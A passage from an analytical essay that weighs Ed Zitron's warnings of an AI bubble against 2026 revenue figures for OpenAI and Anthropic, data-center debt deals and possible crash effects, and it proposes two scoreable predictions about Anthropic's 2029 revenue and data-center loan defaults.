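This is the best news for Zitron's financial case in a long time, but its significance is limited because OpenAI missed a plan that it had raised along the way. The forecast he mocked in April 2025 put the company's 2026 revenue at $29 billion. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter, and if sales stay flat through December it will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth. To reach the forecast, it would then need $10.8 billion from the second and third quarters combined, or $5.4 billion each, which is less than it made in the first. According to Landymore, revenue grew 50%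 between those two quarters. OpenAI will therefore very probably beat that forecast but miss its own target by a wide margin.

People inside OpenAI blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 and customers who weren't spending more. If those customers increased their spending at Anthropic instead, the problem is limited to OpenAI. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will help show whether they did. If both companies have stalled, Zitron's case becomes considerably stronger.

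### Cheaper models

The Hacker News commenter quoted by Tsai knows of people at one company who spend thousands of dollars a month on AI, and thinks far cheaper models could do most of the work. The commenter means open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026) adds that AI companies had been selling below cost to inflate demand and could no longer afford to.

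Anthropic's customers hadn't left by the time of the prospectus. The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that open models catch up on tests but lack the support and the links to a company's other software that keep large customers from switching. That seems right for a bank but less obviously so for a programmer, who can change models in an afternoon.

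A price war could hurt Anthropic even if it kept all its customers. In the second quarter its revenue was $11.6 billion and its computing cost $5.6 billion. If it had halved its prices and customers had used the same amount, revenue would have been $5.8 billion, leaving $200 million after computing, far too little to pay the staff. Customers would use more at lower prices, but then Anthropic would need more computing. The company lists lower prices as a risk in its prospectus. The warning is reasonable even if AI is useful, and it is strongest if AI is so useful that many companies learn to sell it cheaply.

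### Who lent the money

Data centers cost more than even the largest technology companies can comfortably pay from their profits. In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, Zitron quotes the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The bank's economists wrote that the five largest cloud companies would spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026, that this spending was growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow, and that some were borrowing to pay for it. They thought this raised questions about whether the economic expansion could last.

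Zitron introduced the passage as confirmation of what he had been saying. It does support him on spending and debt, and the bank's economists, unlike him, don't sell a newsletter about a bubble. But in that passage they don't say that AI has little use or that the revenue is fake. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI had "better work out" or there would be a problem, and Zitron used that warning for the title of his October post. Slok's warning is also about what happens if AI disappoints, and he doesn't say that it will.

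A 2025 deal for Hyperion, a Meta data center, shows how the risk can move from a tech company to outside lenders. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (2025), Meta had already roughly doubled its debt with a $30 billion bond, so Morgan Stanley arranged for someone else to borrow the money for Hyperion. The investment firm Blue Owl paid about $3 billion for 80% of the project, and Meta kept 20%. Deals like this are financed by bonds sold to investors or by loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. If the company using a data center stops paying, its owner may be unable to repay those lenders, and people whose pensions or insurance policies the lenders hold could lose money too.

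This is more likely to start with a data center whose main customer is OpenAI than with Hyperion. A lender would worry less about Hyperion, because Meta made $42 billion in operating profit in half a year and can pay. Markets have already reacted to OpenAI's troubles. Shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell sharply after the December report, according to trend.at's *OpenAI verfehlt interne Umsatzziele deutlich* (2026).

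Zitron also reported in June that banks feared they might "choke" on data-center debt. He estimated that lenders were providing barely $250 billion a year and would need to provide $500 billion to $1 trillion. The economist Paul Kedrosky told him that large technology companies were selling new shares because debt was getting harder to find. That may be true, but companies also sell shares when prices are high, and share prices were very high in 2026.

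### Early or wrong

In *Bursting Bubbles*, published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Zitron says the bubble is "yet to burst" but clearly about to. He also complains that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that being early is the same as being wrong. He has a point, because the saying comes from investing, where someone who bets on a fall too soon can run out of money before it comes. Zitron says he has no money in the market. A regulator who limits how much data-center debt insurers may hold can also benefit from a warning that comes three years early.

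A crash in 2028 could prove right only the forecasts Zitron left open, such as the undated claim in his October post that OpenAI will "eventually" kill the software company Oracle. His "no later than Q2 2026" forecast would still be wrong, and so would his claim about the price of Cursor, because the sale has already happened.

Zitron's open forecasts should be judged partly by what causes a crash, if one comes. If AI companies default because customers won't pay enough to cover the cost of computing, he will have been right about something important. The hardest case to judge might be a crash caused by cheap, excellent models driving prices down. He would then be right that the companies couldn't pay their bills, but wrong in nearly everything he said about the technology.

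Size should count as well, because some AI company's shares are bound to fall at some point and predicting that is close to a near-tautology. One fair test is whether prices drop below where they were when he gave the warning. If a price has grown to g times its earlier level, it has to fall by more than

1 − 1/g

to get back there. Zitron mentions that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, fell 77% after the dot-com bubble. A fall that big would wipe out any rise up to about 4.3 times. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so the company would have to lose roughly three-quarters of its value to be back at February's level. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic has issued new shares since.) A 30% drop would make dramatic headlines, and people who ignored Zitron in February would still be far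 ahead.

### Two predictions that could be scored

Two of Zitron's warnings are specific enough to turn into predictions. The wording here is not his, and he might not accept it.

*Anthropic will earn less than $174 billion in 2029.* The annual report it has to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, due in early 2030, would settle this. Zitron wrote in June that Anthropic must reach that figure, its own projection, to pay for its computing. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third, the company will earn about $50 billion in 2026 and would then need to grow by about 51% a year:

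$50.3 billion × 1.51³ ≈ $174 billion

That path reaches about $76 billion in 2027, so readers would have a first indication in early 2028. Growth of 51% a year is far slower than Anthropic's recent growth but very fast for a company of its size. The threshold is easier for Anthropic to meet than one based on its current commitments, which have more than doubled since Zitron set the threshold.

*By the end of 2027, borrowers will have defaulted on at least $10 billion of debt that paid for AI data centers.* Rating agencies' default reports and bankruptcy filings would settle this. In IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’*, Zitron said that new data centers would open within six to twelve months, that more would open the year after, and that they would need AI companies able to pay them. If he is right, missed payments should begin before the end of 2027. The threshold is 4% of the $250 billion that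 he thinks lenders provide in a year. A much lower threshold would be too easy to meet, since some company in an industry this large will probably go bankrupt anyway. Private lenders can also hide trouble by quietly giving a borrower more time, so missing the threshold would be weaker evidence against Zitron than reaching it would be for him.

Both predictions still need a probability, which only Zitron can give. They also test different things, since Anthropic could miss $174 billion and survive by raising more money, as OpenAI has done repeatedly.

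### What a crash would change

Luu doesn't much care how these predictions turn out, because he thinks company failures would change who profits from AI but not what it can do. He expects a fair amount of social change even if OpenAI and Anthropic become worthless and models stop improving beyond what the labs have internally today.

Anthropic's accounts support him on existing models. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. If its commitments bankrupted it, a buyer could take over the models and probably run them at a profit.

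The same accounts suggest that a crash could delay the next models. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in those six months, four times what it spent on serving customers. OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses, and if they stopped, research would be the obvious thing to cut. This doesn't contradict Luu, because his extreme case allows for a halt in progress. But a delay of several years would matter a great deal to anyone planning around AI, and he doesn't discuss how likely it is.

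A crash probably wouldn't stop research altogether. Alphabet made $80 billion in operating profit in the first half of 2026 and can pay for its own research. Zitron also told IT Brew that the chips in these data centers have almost no use outside generative AI. If that's true, a wave of bankruptcies would leave behind a lot of computing capacity that only AI developers want, presumably at low prices, and smaller labs might benefit.

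Many of the people who would do badly have never worked in AI or knowingly invested in it. Zitron's October post is most useful on this point. He calculates that nine companies tied to AI, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, make up about 28.9% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. Shares were 37.9% of American household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25.9% at the end of 2000. Revell (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds and workplace retirement plans will soon give ordinary savers a stake in Anthropic too.

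If those nine companies lost half their value and every other share stayed the same, the S&P 500 would fall by about 14.5%. If households' shares fell as much, households would lose about 5.5% of their wealth (0.145 × 0.379). That loss would be unpleasant but survivable on average, though much worse for someone about to retire. The estimate leaves out any job losses when construction stops and any losses on the debt.

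Luu's indifference is a reasonable attitude to competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but a crash would also lose money for people outside that competition, including Luu through his index funds.
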